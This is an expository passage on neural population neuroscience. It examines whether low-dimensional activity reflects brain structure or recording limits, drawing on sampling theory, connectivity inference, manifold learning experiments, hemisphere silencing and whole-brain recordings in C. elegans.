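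Even a population with no structure comes close to this cap. Over eight conditions, the squared correlation between two unrelated neurons averages 1/7 by chance if their rates are normally distributed. Putting m = 1/7 into the formula for 100 neurons gives a dimensionality of about 6.6. So a finding that 100 neurons occupy seven dimensions in such an experiment mostly reflects the number of conditions.

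### Simple tasks give simple pictures

A reach unfolds over time, so experimenters usually follow a changing pattern of activity rather than one fixed pattern per direction. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, described a quantity, neuronal task complexity, that extends the cap to this case. It roughly counts the distinguishable activity patterns an experiment could produce, given that the task covers a limited range and neural activity changes smoothly. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, worked out the theory in detail and tested it on recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys, H and G, that reached in eight directions.

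Monkey H's reaches lasted about 600 milliseconds, and the population's pattern took about 126 milliseconds to change appreciably, so each reach had room for 600/126, or 4.8, distinct patterns. Reaches less than 1.82 radians (104 degrees) apart evoked similar patterns, and a full circle contains 2π/1.82, or 3.5, stretches of that size. Multiplying these two numbers together and by 2/π gives a task complexity of 10.5. Gao and colleagues prove that the participation ratio can't exceed either the task complexity or the number of recorded neurons.

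Monkey H's 109 neurons had a dimensionality of 7.1. Monkey G's 42 neurons had a dimensionality of 4.6, with a task complexity of 8.6. Both dimensionalities are far below the number of neurons, but this doesn't show that the motor cortex confines its activity to a few dimensions. Task complexity also caps dimensionality, and a random surface constrained only to be smooth would reach that cap. Gao and colleagues argue that only a dimensionality far below both the number of neurons and the task complexity shows the circuit itself restricting the activity, and they place both monkeys close to the task-complexity cap. That seems generous for monkey G, which reached only a little over half of the cap, so its circuit may have imposed some further constraint.

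The theory implies that recording more neurons would hardly change these figures. When Gao and colleagues discarded a random two-thirds of monkey H's neurons, or half of monkey G's, and analyzed time and direction separately, dimensionality barely changed. If monkey H's neurons had equal variances, the shortcut formula would also predict little change, since a dimensionality of 7.1 from 109 neurons implies an m of about 0.133 and a ceiling of about 7.5 for any number of neurons. Gao and colleagues estimate that dimensionality during this task would not exceed 10.5 even if all 500 million neurons in the macaque motor cortex were recorded, as long as the unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones.

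Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, asked whether low dimensionality requires organized wiring. They studied a model network of 800 neurons whose connection strengths were drawn independently at random from a distribution with a mean of zero. Cortical activity typically stays correlated with itself for about 100 milliseconds and a reach lasts about a second, so a recording of one movement contains about ten independent samples. Over windows longer than one correlation time, the random network produced dimensionalities as low as those measured in reaching monkeys, but it did not match the data over shorter windows.

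This doesn't show that the motor cortex is randomly wired. Zhao and colleagues warn that their theory is least reliable when external input is strong enough to nearly suppress the network's own fluctuations. For recordings this short, the dimensionalities their theory allows span a range of only about three and barely differ from those of independent neurons. They conclude that current measurements of dimensionality can't distinguish random from structured wiring, and suggest that a better test would compare the directions in which activity fluctuates under two different inputs. In the random network, those directions diverge quickly as the inputs get stronger, even while the average responses stay similar.

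These results support the premise that neuroscientists would have found low-dimensional activity however the brain worked, at least in simple tasks. But the cause seems to be mostly the design of the experiments rather than a shortage of recorded neurons. The movements are short and the tasks are simple, so recording every neuron in the motor cortex during the same eight reaches would still give a low dimensionality. For this reason Gao and Ganguli recommend harder tasks as well as larger recordings.

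### Why a small sample can get the shape right

A sample can have the right dimensionality and still distort the trajectory. The shape of a trajectory depends on the distances between its points, so a good sample has to preserve those distances.

Suppose an area contains 10,000 neurons, and each fires one spike per second faster in one state than in another. The squared distance between the states is 10,000. An experimenter who records 100 of the neurons finds a squared distance of 100, multiplies by 100 to account for the unrecorded neurons, and gets the right answer. Suppose instead that only one neuron differs between the two states, by 100 spikes per second. The squared distance is again 10,000, but 99 percent of samples miss that neuron and show no difference. The other 1 percent give an estimate of 1,000,000. If 100 neurons differ by 10 spikes per second each, about 37 percent of samples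 miss all of them.

Gao and colleagues generalize this with the mathematics of random projections. Recording some of an area's neurons casts a shadow of the full trajectory onto the axes of the recorded cells. If the trajectory has no special alignment with the axes of particular neurons, this shadow is about as faithful as one cast in a random direction, and mathematicians know how much distortion to expect from those. For an area with N neurons, it is enough to record

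M = (q/ε²) × (c₁ log C + c₂ log N + c₃)

of them. Here q is the number of task variables (such as time and direction), C is the task complexity, ε is the largest fractional error in any distance along the trajectory, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants. The size of the area enters only through its logarithm. Between a million neurons and a billion, the natural logarithm rises from 13.8 to 20.7, so a thousandfold increase in neurons raises that term by half. For a monkey reaching to any point on a sphere around its shoulder, Gao and colleagues estimate that recording about 300 neurons would recover the trajectories with an error of at most 20 percent.

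Because no one could compare a sample with the whole motor cortex, the researchers treated the 109 and 42 recorded neurons as the complete populations and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them. The number of neurons needed for a given accuracy rose with the logarithm of the trajectory's duration, as the theory predicts. Random samples of neurons did about as well as random mixtures of all the recorded neurons, which would not have happened if the trajectory had depended on a handful of cells.

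That result matters for the recording-limits argument because it could have come out differently. If a few specialized cells had carried the trajectory, different samples would have given different shapes, and the population description would have failed. But the test covers only the step from 109 neurons down to a few dozen. For the brain, the important step is from 500 million neurons to 109, and there the result depends on assuming that the unrecorded neurons behave like the recorded ones.

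The formula also applies only to activity averaged over many trials. For single trials, Gao and Ganguli give a rough condition. If the signal occupies d dimensions, then the number of neurons M and the number of trials P must each exceed d, and

SNR × √(M × P) > d,

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio of each neuron. With 20 dimensions and an SNR of 0.1, the product M × P has to exceed 40,000. An experimenter could get there with a little over 200 neurons and 200 trials, or with 400 neurons and just over 100 trials. The total number of neurons in the area doesn't appear in the condition. Noise therefore limits single-trial descriptions, but researchers can make up for it with either more neurons or more trials.

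### Does it matter which neurons are in the sample?

Barack and Krakauer claim that trajectories do not depend on which neurons the experimenter samples. This should hold approximately, up to a change of scale and orientation, when activity is spread over many neurons, the recorded neurons are statistically like the rest, and the sample is large enough for the task. The monkeys' motor cortex seems to meet these conditions, though the evidence is limited to 109 neurons.

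Sparse codes violate the first condition, as in the example of the single neuron that differed by 100 spikes per second. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, sparser activity required a larger sample throughout, though the required sample still grew with the logarithm of task complexity. Electrodes make sparse codes harder to detect because they are biased toward fast-firing neurons and are therefore most likely to miss the rarely active cells. Activity in a recording can therefore look distributed partly because the electrodes missed those cells.

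Distinct cell types are a problem for the second condition. Most recordings don't identify cell types, so the resulting trajectory blends the activity of all of them. Gao and colleagues say that researchers who could identify the types might define a separate state space for each and apply the theory to each type separately. But they add that if the types are strongly coupled, the circuit's collective state may not divide cleanly by type. The LIP recordings show the problem with blending, since the population analyses there barely picked out the target neurons.

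Blending is worse when researchers can't separate the spikes of individual neurons. Keller, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *The Limited Utility of Multiunit Data in Differentiating Neuronal Population Activity*, studied two cell types in the mouse striatum. They measured the shape of each type's spikes, simulated a population of both types, and summed its spikes into one signal like the one an electrode picks up when no single cell stands out. From that signal they could predict the firing rate of one type, the medium spiny neurons, with over 70 percent accuracy. Accuracy for both types together never exceeded 50 percent, even though they knew the spike shapes in advance. Recording this way would lead researchers toward a description that ignores cell type, whether or not cell type mattered.

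Neurons with different properties may sit in different places, so a larger array that reaches new tissue may sample a different population. Gao and colleagues therefore limit their theory to a single region where these neurons are well mixed, and would apply it to each region separately. They name the prefrontal, parietal, premotor and motor cortices and the hippocampus as such regions. If a behavior depends on several regions, an accurate trajectory from one of them is only a partial account of the behavior.

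*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) considers an experimenter who already knows the true equations of a population's shared dynamics and how each recorded neuron relates to them. Even then, the paper finds, the reconstruction is right on average but can vary greatly from one sample to the next if the sampling is extremely sparse. This is compatible with the more optimistic results on reaching, where a few hundred neurons were plenty for a very simple task, but it is a reason to check before extending them to harder tasks.

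Even where the invariance claim holds, it supports the Hopfieldian view less than Barack and Krakauer suggest. Suppose five command cells drive the other 9,995 neurons in an area. Each driven neuron reflects the commands with its own weight, so almost any sample of 100 neurons would recover the same trajectory. Yet about 95 percent of those samples would include none of the five cells that produce it. Since the trajectory is the same whether or not a sample includes the command cells, we can't tell from the trajectory alone which neurons produce it.

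### Where sampling misleads about mechanism

Missing neurons distort claims about which cell drives which more than they distort population descriptions. Suppose neuron X drives both Y and Z, and neither Y nor Z affects the other. Let X have a variance of 1, and let Y and Z each equal X plus independent noise with a variance of 1. If an experimenter records only Y and Z, a linear model that predicts Z from Y has a best weight of 0.5, so Y appears to influence Z. If X is also recorded and added to the model, the weight on Y drops to zero. But when researchers record one neuron in 10,000, X is nearly always missing.

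Recording every neuron does not solve this, as Das and Fiete (2019) found in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits*. They applied sophisticated inference methods to large amounts of data from every cell in simulated circuits whose neurons strongly influence one another. The methods still tended to infer connections between cells that were strongly correlated but unconnected. *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020), a post by Fiete Lab, traces the error to a mismatch between the real dynamics and the statistical model researchers fit to them, and describes such a mismatch as inevitable in practice.

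In a variant of the example, Y and Z respond to X only when it is positive, and each has independent noise with a variance of 0.1. The experimenter records all three cells and fits a linear model to predict Z from X and Y. A straight line can't capture the threshold in Z's response to X, but Y has the same threshold. The model therefore gives Y a weight of about 0.48, although Y has no influence on Z. More data would make the experimenter more confident in this weight but would not correct it.

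Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) proposes that experimenters briefly suppress the network with a simple input and record it while it is far from its usual state, which could reduce the bias in the inferred circuit. Because this method relies on an intervention rather than a larger sample, a complete recording of activity, without the wiring, would not by itself make single-neuron explanation reliable.

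A little wiring information can greatly improve a model of neural activity. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) searched for models of activity in a simulated zebrafish whose circuit was known. In that circuit, one population of neurons, ePT, sends structured input to another, lPT. The best model found without wiring information largely missed this input and explained lPT's activity by connections within lPT that did not exist. When the researchers pushed this model into an extreme state, it oscillated in ways that the simulated circuit did not. Another search started from a list of which ePT-to-lPT connections existed, without their strengths. The resulting model recovered both the signs of the connections and the pattern of their strengths. However, the list came from the simulation, so it had none of the errors that a real anatomical map would contain.

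A small, noisy sample distorts a circuit diagram more than a population description, and this difference is the best mathematical support for the recording-limits argument. Researchers who record a few hundred neurons out of millions, with no wiring data, can get a population trajectory approximately right, but a circuit diagram inferred from the same recordings will probably include connections that don't exist. A careful researcher would therefore publish the trajectory even if the brain worked through specific circuits.

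The same difficulty arises with single neurons. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the spike with equations for the membrane's voltage and for hidden variables that govern the flow of ions through it. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) tested whether single-neuron models trained only on current and voltage could recover those hidden states and their dynamics. It concludes that recovering the states does not prove that a model has the right mechanism, though it limits this finding to the models it tested. So even a researcher with an excellent signal from one cell can fit the data with the wrong mechanism.

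Researchers can still learn some facts about a network's wiring from a small sample. Dahmen's *The strongly recurrent regime of cortical networks* derives relations between a network's connections and its activity that researchers can apply to recordings of a few hundred neurons. The covariances between pairs of recorded cells can reveal statistical properties of the whole network's connections, such as how varied they are. A random sample of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs, which is a reasonable basis for estimating a population average, though it does not show which neuron connects to which.

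## Evidence that population structure belongs to the brain

The third premise of the recording-limits argument is that no independent evidence requires population-level explanation. Low-dimensional population activity is weak evidence against this premise, because short, simple tasks produce it in almost any circuit. Better evidence comes from experiments whose results depend on how a population is organized and could have come out differently.

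### A convenience or a mechanism

*Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (Humphries, 2020) distinguishes two things neuroscientists can mean when they reduce a recording to a few dimensions. On the weak principle, dimension reduction is a convenient tool that condenses the activity of many neurons into a few shared sequences, removes the fluctuations of individual cells, and helps the analyst see what information the group carries. On the strong principle, the circuit itself computes with those few dimensions, and the brain uses many neurons to run this smaller system because neurons are fragile and synapses are unreliable. The most extreme form of the strong principle treats a cell's tuning as a side effect, so a neuron fires before a mouse turns left because it contributes heavily to the trajectory of population activity that represents "left".

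Someone who accepts the recording-limits argument can also accept the weak principle. The dispute is over the strong one, and counting dimensions can't resolve it. Humphries shows this with a recording by Stringer and colleagues of about 10,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex, in which 128 shared components accounted for about 86 percent of the variance. Stringer and colleagues called this high-dimensional, but 128 is only about 1 percent of the possible number. That count may be too low, because the microscope took two frames per second, and such long time steps make loosely related neurons look correlated. It may also be too high, because the method was linear and would count extra dimensions if the activity lay on a curved surface.

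Humphries proposes several better tests. Researchers could record more neurons from the same population and see whether the number of dimensions stops growing, as the strong principle predicts. But Gao and colleagues showed that a simple task limits the number of dimensions in any circuit, so a plateau would be weak evidence unless the task was demanding. Researchers could also compare a recording with a null model, an artificial data set that lacks the structure being tested. Humphries adds that even with a complete recording, researchers would need a causal manipulation to show that the brain uses its low-dimensional activity.

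### Why extra dimensions help a readout

Some evidence for population-level explanation concerns the benefits of many dimensions. Suppose a monkey sees picture A or B, then picture A′ or B′, and should respond only if the letters differ. This is the exclusive-or problem, in which the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two conditions holds. Suppose also that neuron 1 fires when the first picture is B, and neuron 2 fires when the second is B′. A linear readout, such as a simplified downstream neuron, multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight, adds the results and responds if the sum exceeds a threshold.

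No choice of weights lets the readout solve the problem using only these two neurons. The readout must stay silent when both neurons are silent, so the threshold can't be negative. It must respond when either neuron fires alone, so each weight must exceed the threshold. The sum of the two weights then exceeds the threshold too, and the readout wrongly responds to B followed by B′. A third neuron that fires only when both pictures are B fixes this.

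| Pictures | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 2 × neuron 3 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A′ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| B, A′ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A, B′ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| B, B′ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

A threshold of 0.5 now gives the right answer every time. With two neurons, the four conditions are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. The third neuron lifts one corner off the page, so the activity spans three dimensions instead of two and a flat plane can separate the pairs.

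Neuron 3 has mixed selectivity, because its response depends on a combination of task variables. The combination must also be non-linear, because if neuron 3 only added the activity of neurons 1 and 2, the readout could get the same result by changing its weights on those two neurons.

The benefit grows quickly with the number of conditions. There are 16 ways to sort four conditions into "respond" and "don't respond". A linear readout of the square can produce 14 of them, and with the third dimension it can produce all 16. Four yes-or-no variables make 16 conditions, which can be sorted in 65,536 ways. If population activity spans 15 dimensions across those conditions, a linear readout can learn any of these ways by changing its weights, whereas a design with a dedicated cell for each would need 65,536 cells.

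Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, studied this kind of tuning in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. The monkeys saw two pictures in sequence, each shown for half a second and followed by a one-second delay. In one version of the task, they judged whether a second sequence matched the first. In the other, they picked out the two pictures, in order, from a set of three.

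The researchers could decode the task type and the pictures both from neurons that each responded to one variable and from neurons with only mixed selectivity. They estimated dimensionality by counting how many two-way sortings of the task conditions a linear readout could learn to a set accuracy, then taking a logarithm of that count. This measure differs from the participation ratio. Dimensionality was lower on trials where the monkey made a mistake, but this difference disappeared when the researchers removed the non-linear mixed selectivity.

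A distracted monkey might make more mistakes and also have weaker neural responses, so the drop need not have caused the errors. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, a study of mice, gives some evidence against this explanation. The mice had to combine a remembered cue with a later one to know which way to turn for a reward, another exclusive-or problem. In the retrosplenial cortex, a region involved in navigation, the information per cell about the correct direction was 86 percent lower on error trials. The mice seemed engaged on those trials, which were scattered among the correct ones and took about as long. The finding is still a correlation, but inattention is a less likely explanation for it.

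Humphries points out that mixed selectivity doesn't favor the strong principle, because a mixed code can have many dimensions. In the exclusive-or example, the extra dimension solves the problem. So Rigotti and colleagues' result supports a population-level explanation but not the idea that the brain works in few dimensions.

It also doesn't exclude a Sherringtonian explanation. Barack and Krakauer say that dimensionality is a feature of the population that can't be reduced to individual neurons, but in the example we can name the cell that adds the third dimension and describe what it does. The dimensionality of the average activity can be calculated from the average responses of individual neurons, so researchers could measure the neurons one at a time. Flexibility is a better reason to prefer the population account, since one set of neurons with mixed selectivity can serve a huge number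 of rules, including ones the animal has never needed.

### Learning inside and outside the manifold

If a manifold is only an analyst's summary, animals should have no particular trouble producing activity that lies off it. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues tested this in *Neural constraints on learning* (2014) with a brain-computer interface, which turned recorded neural activity into cursor movement. Monkeys controlled the cursor with activity from about 90 units (neurons or small clusters of them) in the motor cortex. Describing that activity took about ten linear dimensions on average.

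Each day the researchers first found the manifold and used it to set up a mapping from neural activity to cursor movement. They then changed the mapping in one of two ways, and the monkeys had to relearn how to control the cursor. In a simplified case, two neurons always fire at the same rate, anywhere from 10 to 30 spikes per second. The manifold is the line on which their rates are equal. Under the original mapping, the cursor's speed to the right is the sum of the two rates minus 40, so the pattern (30, 30) moves it right and (10, 10) moves it left.

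A change within the manifold might reverse the cursor's direction, so the monkey would have to produce the familiar pattern (10, 10) to move it right. A change outside the manifold might set the cursor's speed to the first neuron's rate minus the second's. Every familiar pattern would then leave the cursor still, and the monkey would need an unfamiliar one, such as (30, 10), to move it.

Sadtler and colleagues compared 42 sessions with a change inside the manifold and 54 with a change outside it, across two monkeys, and scored learning from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The monkeys readily learned to control the cursor after changes inside the manifold, but learned significantly less after changes outside it.

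A shortage of recorded neurons doesn't easily explain why the monkeys had difficulty leaving the manifold. A small sample might have led the researchers to describe the activity in ten dimensions, but it wouldn't make the other dimensions harder for the monkeys to use. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* mentions simple experiments and structured connections within the network as two possible sources of low-dimensional activity. If simple experiments were the only source, the monkeys should have been able to leave the manifold once the task rewarded them for doing so. Their difficulty therefore points toward the connections.

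*Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* reproduces part of Sadtler and colleagues' result in a simulated network that reached for eight targets. Rotating the network's activity within its manifold didn't disrupt performance, but rotating it outside the manifold did. The researchers left the network's connections unchanged, so some of the disruption comes from reading out directions in which the activity hardly varies. Sadtler and colleagues' result is stronger evidence because their monkeys had time to learn new patterns and mostly didn't.

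Humphries describes later work in which Golub and colleagues found that the monkeys' set of activity patterns stayed the same when they learned a change inside the manifold. The monkeys seem to have reassigned these patterns to new movements, perhaps by changing the input to the recorded neurons. The same limit may apply to people. The University of Pittsburgh's *A Pitt Discovery About Learning Comes Full Circle* reports a study in which participants moved an avatar using only their brain activity. They adapted quickly when a new mapping stayed within their manifold and made little progress when it didn't.

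The limit on the monkeys' learning was shown only over hours, so it may not be permanent. Humphries notes that no one has yet shown it for natural learning, without an interface. The explanation of the limit is also open. Sadtler and colleagues think the manifold presumably reflects constraints imposed by the underlying circuitry. A Sherringtonian can agree and conclude that the circuitry is the primary explanation.

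### Silencing one or both hemispheres

A mouse that has to wait before moving keeps its plan in mind during the delay, and neurons in its premotor cortex show preparatory activity that predicts the coming movement. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, used light to switch off this area temporarily in one or both hemispheres. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, set out three explanations that the experiment could separate:

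- Each hemisphere maintains the preparatory activity by itself, through connections among its own neurons.
- The two hemispheres depend on each other, so neither can maintain the activity alone.
- Each hemisphere can maintain the activity alone, and connections between them let one restore the other.

Silencing one hemisphere pushed its activity away from the normal pattern, but the activity recovered quickly after the silencing ended. When the researchers silenced both hemispheres, the activity didn't recover by the end of the delay. This supports the third explanation.

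Suppose we represent the plan in each hemisphere by a number, +1 for a movement to the right and −1 for one to the left, and each hemisphere closes half the gap between itself and the other every 100 milliseconds. If we set the left hemisphere to 0 while the right holds steady at +1, the left returns to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. If we set both to 0, neither contains anything from which the other could recover the plan. (These numbers are invented, and the real activity is a pattern across many cells.)

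This experiment gives good evidence that a pattern across the population matters. Silencing removed many spikes, yet the network restored the pattern that predicted the movement. Humphries counts this kind of robustness in favor of the strong principle, since a circuit that used all its dimensions should lose something when it loses neurons. But Li and colleagues' result also depends on the wiring between the two hemispheres, which lets each stand in for the other. Wang, Abe and colleagues (2025), two of whom worked on the silencing experiment, say it remains unclear how circuits come to have such persistent and robust activity.

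Manipulating single cells can also test population descriptions. Humphries describes work by Briggman and colleagues on a cluster of neurons in the leech that can produce the nerve signals for either swimming or crawling. Some neurons behaved very differently during the two behaviors, but changing their voltage didn't affect which one the cluster produced. The researchers then used a population analysis to find the neuron that contributed most to separating the trajectories of population activity for swimming and crawling. Lowering that neuron's voltage biased the cluster toward swimming, and raising it biased it toward crawling.

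Both sides can cite this result, because the population analysis found a cause that an analysis of individual tuning had missed, and that cause was a single identified neuron.

Interventions can also mislead. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one brain region disrupts singing immediately, while destroying it causes only a temporary deficit. Sudden silencing disturbs other circuits that the region feeds, so the disruption doesn't show what the region itself contributes. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing silencing in one hemisphere with silencing in both, since the three explanations predict different patterns of recovery.

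### Do neurons share a single decision?

While a monkey makes a decision, some neurons in its premotor cortex steadily increase their firing rates, and the rates of others rise and then fall. In *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025) tested whether these neurons nonetheless follow the same hidden quantity on each trial. Two monkeys, T and O, judged whether a checkerboard had more red or more green squares and touched a target of that color.

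The model represents the decision by a number, x, that changes over time according to

dx/dt = −D × (slope of Φ at x) + √(2D) × noise.

We can picture x as a ball rolling on a landscape of height Φ while random kicks push it around. D sets the size of the kicks and how strongly the slope pulls. The trial ends when the ball reaches the boundary for the left or right choice. Each neuron's firing rate depends on x through its own tuning curve. If one neuron fires more the further x moves to the right, and another fires most when x is in the middle, their average responses will look different even though both follow the same decision.

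The researchers first fitted a separate model to each neuron, and the resulting landscapes were very similar, with an average correlation of about 0.86 in monkey T and 0.88 in monkey O. Each landscape sloped down toward the correct choice and had one barrier on the way to the wrong one. Errors happened when noise pushed the decision over the barrier.

Neurons with similar landscapes can still move separately, just as two balls can roll on identical landscapes and end up on opposite sides. So Genkin and colleagues fitted a second model in which all the neurons recorded in a session shared one x. This model has less freedom and should fit worse if the neurons follow separate paths.

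For monkey T, the shared model fitted better than the separate models and explained a similar share of the variation in spike times (25 percent against 27 percent). For monkey O, the overall fit was about the same, but the shared model explained significantly less of the variation (15 percent against 19 percent). The researchers also predicted each neuron's activity from the value of x inferred from the other neurons. In monkey T, these predictions were much more accurate than those based on the neuron's own average response. In monkey O, the advantage just missed statistical significance (P = 0.07).

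The shared x also predicted the monkeys' choices, though the model had no information about choices when the researchers fitted it.

| Median accuracy in predicting the choice (chance is 50 percent) | Separate model for each neuron | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey T | 68.7% | 89.9% |
| Monkey O | 59.2% | 73.2% |

In their 2023 preprint, Genkin and colleagues recorded a median of six neurons at once per session in monkey T and four in monkey O, with a maximum of 19. They also selected neurons whose activity differed enough between the two choices. The results therefore don't show that the "entire population" encodes the same variable, and the data from monkey O may be too limited to detect neurons that follow separate paths. The evidence from monkey T is much stronger. Recording few neurons would make it harder to predict one from the others, so the small sample is unlikely to explain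 why the prediction succeeded there.

The model shows that neurons share a decision variable, but not which circuit produces it. Genkin and colleagues simulated a classical network with two pools of excitatory neurons, one for each choice, which compete through inhibitory neurons. It produced the same kind of landscape as the monkeys' neurons. They then built a network with distributed connections that had the same underlying dynamics but much more varied responses in its individual units.

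The monkeys' data look more like what the distributed network would produce. With two pools, activity follows a path that stays within two linear dimensions, because all the neurons in a pool have the same tuning curve. In the premotor cortex, the first three principal components accounted for 56.0, 26.8 and 5.2 percent of the variance, and the path extended into further dimensions. One number can describe the decision even when the firing rates trace a curve through many dimensions. The decision dynamics are therefore compatible with both circuits, and researchers had to look at the tuning of individual neurons to tell them apart.

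### Population patterns that single neurons can produce

Simpler properties of single neurons can also produce apparent population structure. Suppose 100 neurons have unrelated activity that changes smoothly, so a short recording contains only about ten independent samples. Chance correlations alone then reduce the recording's dimensionality to about 8.

A common way to check for structure is to shuffle each neuron's activity in time and compare the result with the original. If the recording has 1,000 values per neuron, shuffling makes those values nearly independent and raises the dimensionality to about 91. The original recording would look highly organized by comparison, although its neurons are unrelated, because shuffling removes the smoothness of each neuron's activity as well as any relationship between neurons. Humphries mentions more advanced null models that preserve features of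 the data. In this example, shifting each neuron's whole record by a different random delay would preserve the smoothness, and the dimensionality would stay at about 8.

This problem affects some experiments more than others. The drop in dimensionality that Rigotti and colleagues found depends on how individual neurons combine task variables, so it may follow from changes in single-neuron tuning. Such changes are harder to use as an explanation for the prediction of one neuron from others in monkey T. That prediction was more accurate than using the neuron's average response, so the neurons must have shared something that varied from trial to trial.

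Rotation in recordings from the motor cortex is another possible by-product. Barack and Krakauer describe movement as a two-stage process. Planning moves the population to a particular starting state, and a second system then produces the movement through rotational dynamics, in which the state travels around a loop. On this view, the state at one moment determines where the population goes next. Researchers have long disputed whether the rotation in the recordings shows this.

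Suppose the firing rates of four neurons peak one after another during a reach. Each neuron's rate is 20 spikes per second plus 10 times the cosine of the difference between a steadily increasing angle and the angle at which that neuron peaks, which is 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees for the first through fourth neurons. The first neuron's rate minus the third's, divided by 20, is the cosine of the increasing angle, and the second's minus the fourth's, divided by 20, is its sine. Plotted as horizontal and vertical positions, these two values trace a circle.

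The neurons in this example need not influence one another, since an external signal could trigger each of them on a schedule. Finding the same rotation in every reach doesn't rule this out. If a stronger reach doubles each neuron's swing above and below 20, the circle doubles in size, but the position still takes the same time to go round. A sequence of independently timed neurons can therefore satisfy the same equation of rotation as a population whose current state drives its next one.

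Researchers could test whether the population's own state or an external schedule drives the rotation by shifting the activity partway through a movement. If the population's own state drives it, activity pushed a quarter-turn ahead should stay a quarter-turn ahead, whereas under an external schedule it should return to where it would have been. But a return wouldn't necessarily mean that an external schedule drives the neurons, because a connected brain area might also restore the original path, as the intact hemisphere did in Li and colleagues' mice. A rotation would be much better evidence for population dynamics if researchers could control the inputs from other areas while they shifted the activity.

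### Grid cells and the Sherringtonian reply

Barack and Krakauer list several difficulties for their own view. Individual grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations, seem to carry information about an animal's position. Some dopamine neurons signal the difference between expected and received reward. Brain regions are also connected by specific pathways, which seems surprising if the details of wiring are secondary.

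Barack and Krakauer reply that a cell's response can result from the population's solution to a problem. An animal can track its position by adding up its own movements, and the best way to do this corresponds mathematically to a ring in a space of spatial frequencies. They say that once a network has this ring, grid cells develop in it. They would treat the ring as the primary explanation of navigation and put both the grid cells and the wiring between regions at the second level.

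That reply shows how grid cells could arise from a population, but it doesn't show that the population comes first in the explanation. Evolution or learning could produce particular connections because they solve the problem, and the ring would then describe what the resulting circuit does. Humphries cites grid cells as evidence for the other side, because the correlations among them remain stable over long periods, as he would expect from a low-dimensional system.

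He is more worried by features that population models leave out. A survey of the mouse cortex found 117 classes of neuron, but network models can reproduce its low-dimensional dynamics with almost no distinctions between cells. The units in those models also only add their inputs and apply a curve to the result, while real neurons can perform more complicated operations in their dendrites, the branches that receive input. If only the population dynamics matter, it is unclear why the brain has so many classes of neuron and such complex dendrites. These features might stabilize or help produce the dynamics, but then an explanation of the dynamics would need to include them.

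Humphries suspects that the brain works in both ways. He finds the best evidence for low-dimensional systems where the brain controls simple movements or tracks a simple quantity, such as head direction. The visual system must represent a far more varied world, and its activity seems to have many more dimensions. But he warns against treating any area as an isolated system, because a recording of one area shows only part of the activity of a connected brain.

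Barack and Krakauer concede that the Sherringtonian view can accept population codes if each neuron has a particular role because of its properties. By their account, population phenomena count against the view only if attempts to explain them through local circuits fail. Researchers couldn't properly attempt such an explanation in either the learning experiments or the recordings of decisions, because they didn't know how the neurons were connected.

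## What nearly complete recordings and wiring diagrams showed

In a few small animals, researchers can now record almost every neuron. For some, they also have a connectome, a complete map of the connections in all or part of a nervous system. Studies of these animals provide a fresh test of the recording-limits argument. If the argument is right, population-level explanation should be less common in these studies.

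### Every neuron in a worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that these neurons are identifiable and consistent across individuals, and that their connections vary little between animals. A researcher can therefore find the neuron called AVA in any worm and look up its connections, which nobody can do for a neuron in a monkey's cortex.

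Kato, Kaplan and colleagues (2015), in *Global Brain Dynamics Embed the Motor Command Sequence of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used calcium imaging to record nearly all the neurons in the worm's brain at once. They could have reported what each cell does, but their main result was a trajectory of the whole brain's state. A large proportion of the neurons took part in coordinated activity, and the brain's state moved around a cycle that matched a sequence of actions in which a worm crawls forward, backs up, turns and crawls forward again. The researchers had immobilized the worms, so the cycle did not depend on the movements themselves. *Generalizable Machine Learning in Neuroscience Using Graph Neural Networks* reports that three principal components captured about 65 percent of the variation, and that the same structure appeared in all five worms.

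Because the cells have names, researchers can say which ones make up the cycle. *Sensorimotor integration in Caenorhabditis elegans* describes two groups that alternate. AVB, RIB and certain motor neurons become active together while AVA, AVE, RIM, AIB and other motor neurons go quiet, and then the roles reverse. Three kinds of head motor neuron are briefly active at each switch. Recordings from freely crawling worms show similar correlations, though some details differ.

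If each group had ten cells that always rose and fell together, PCA would find a direction with positive weights on one group and negative weights on the other, and the brain's position along that direction would show which group was active. Anyone with the two lists of cells could translate the trajectory into statements about cells and back without losing information. So a complete recording doesn't settle which description comes first in the explanation. But it makes each neuron's identity easy to include, and worm researchers do include it.

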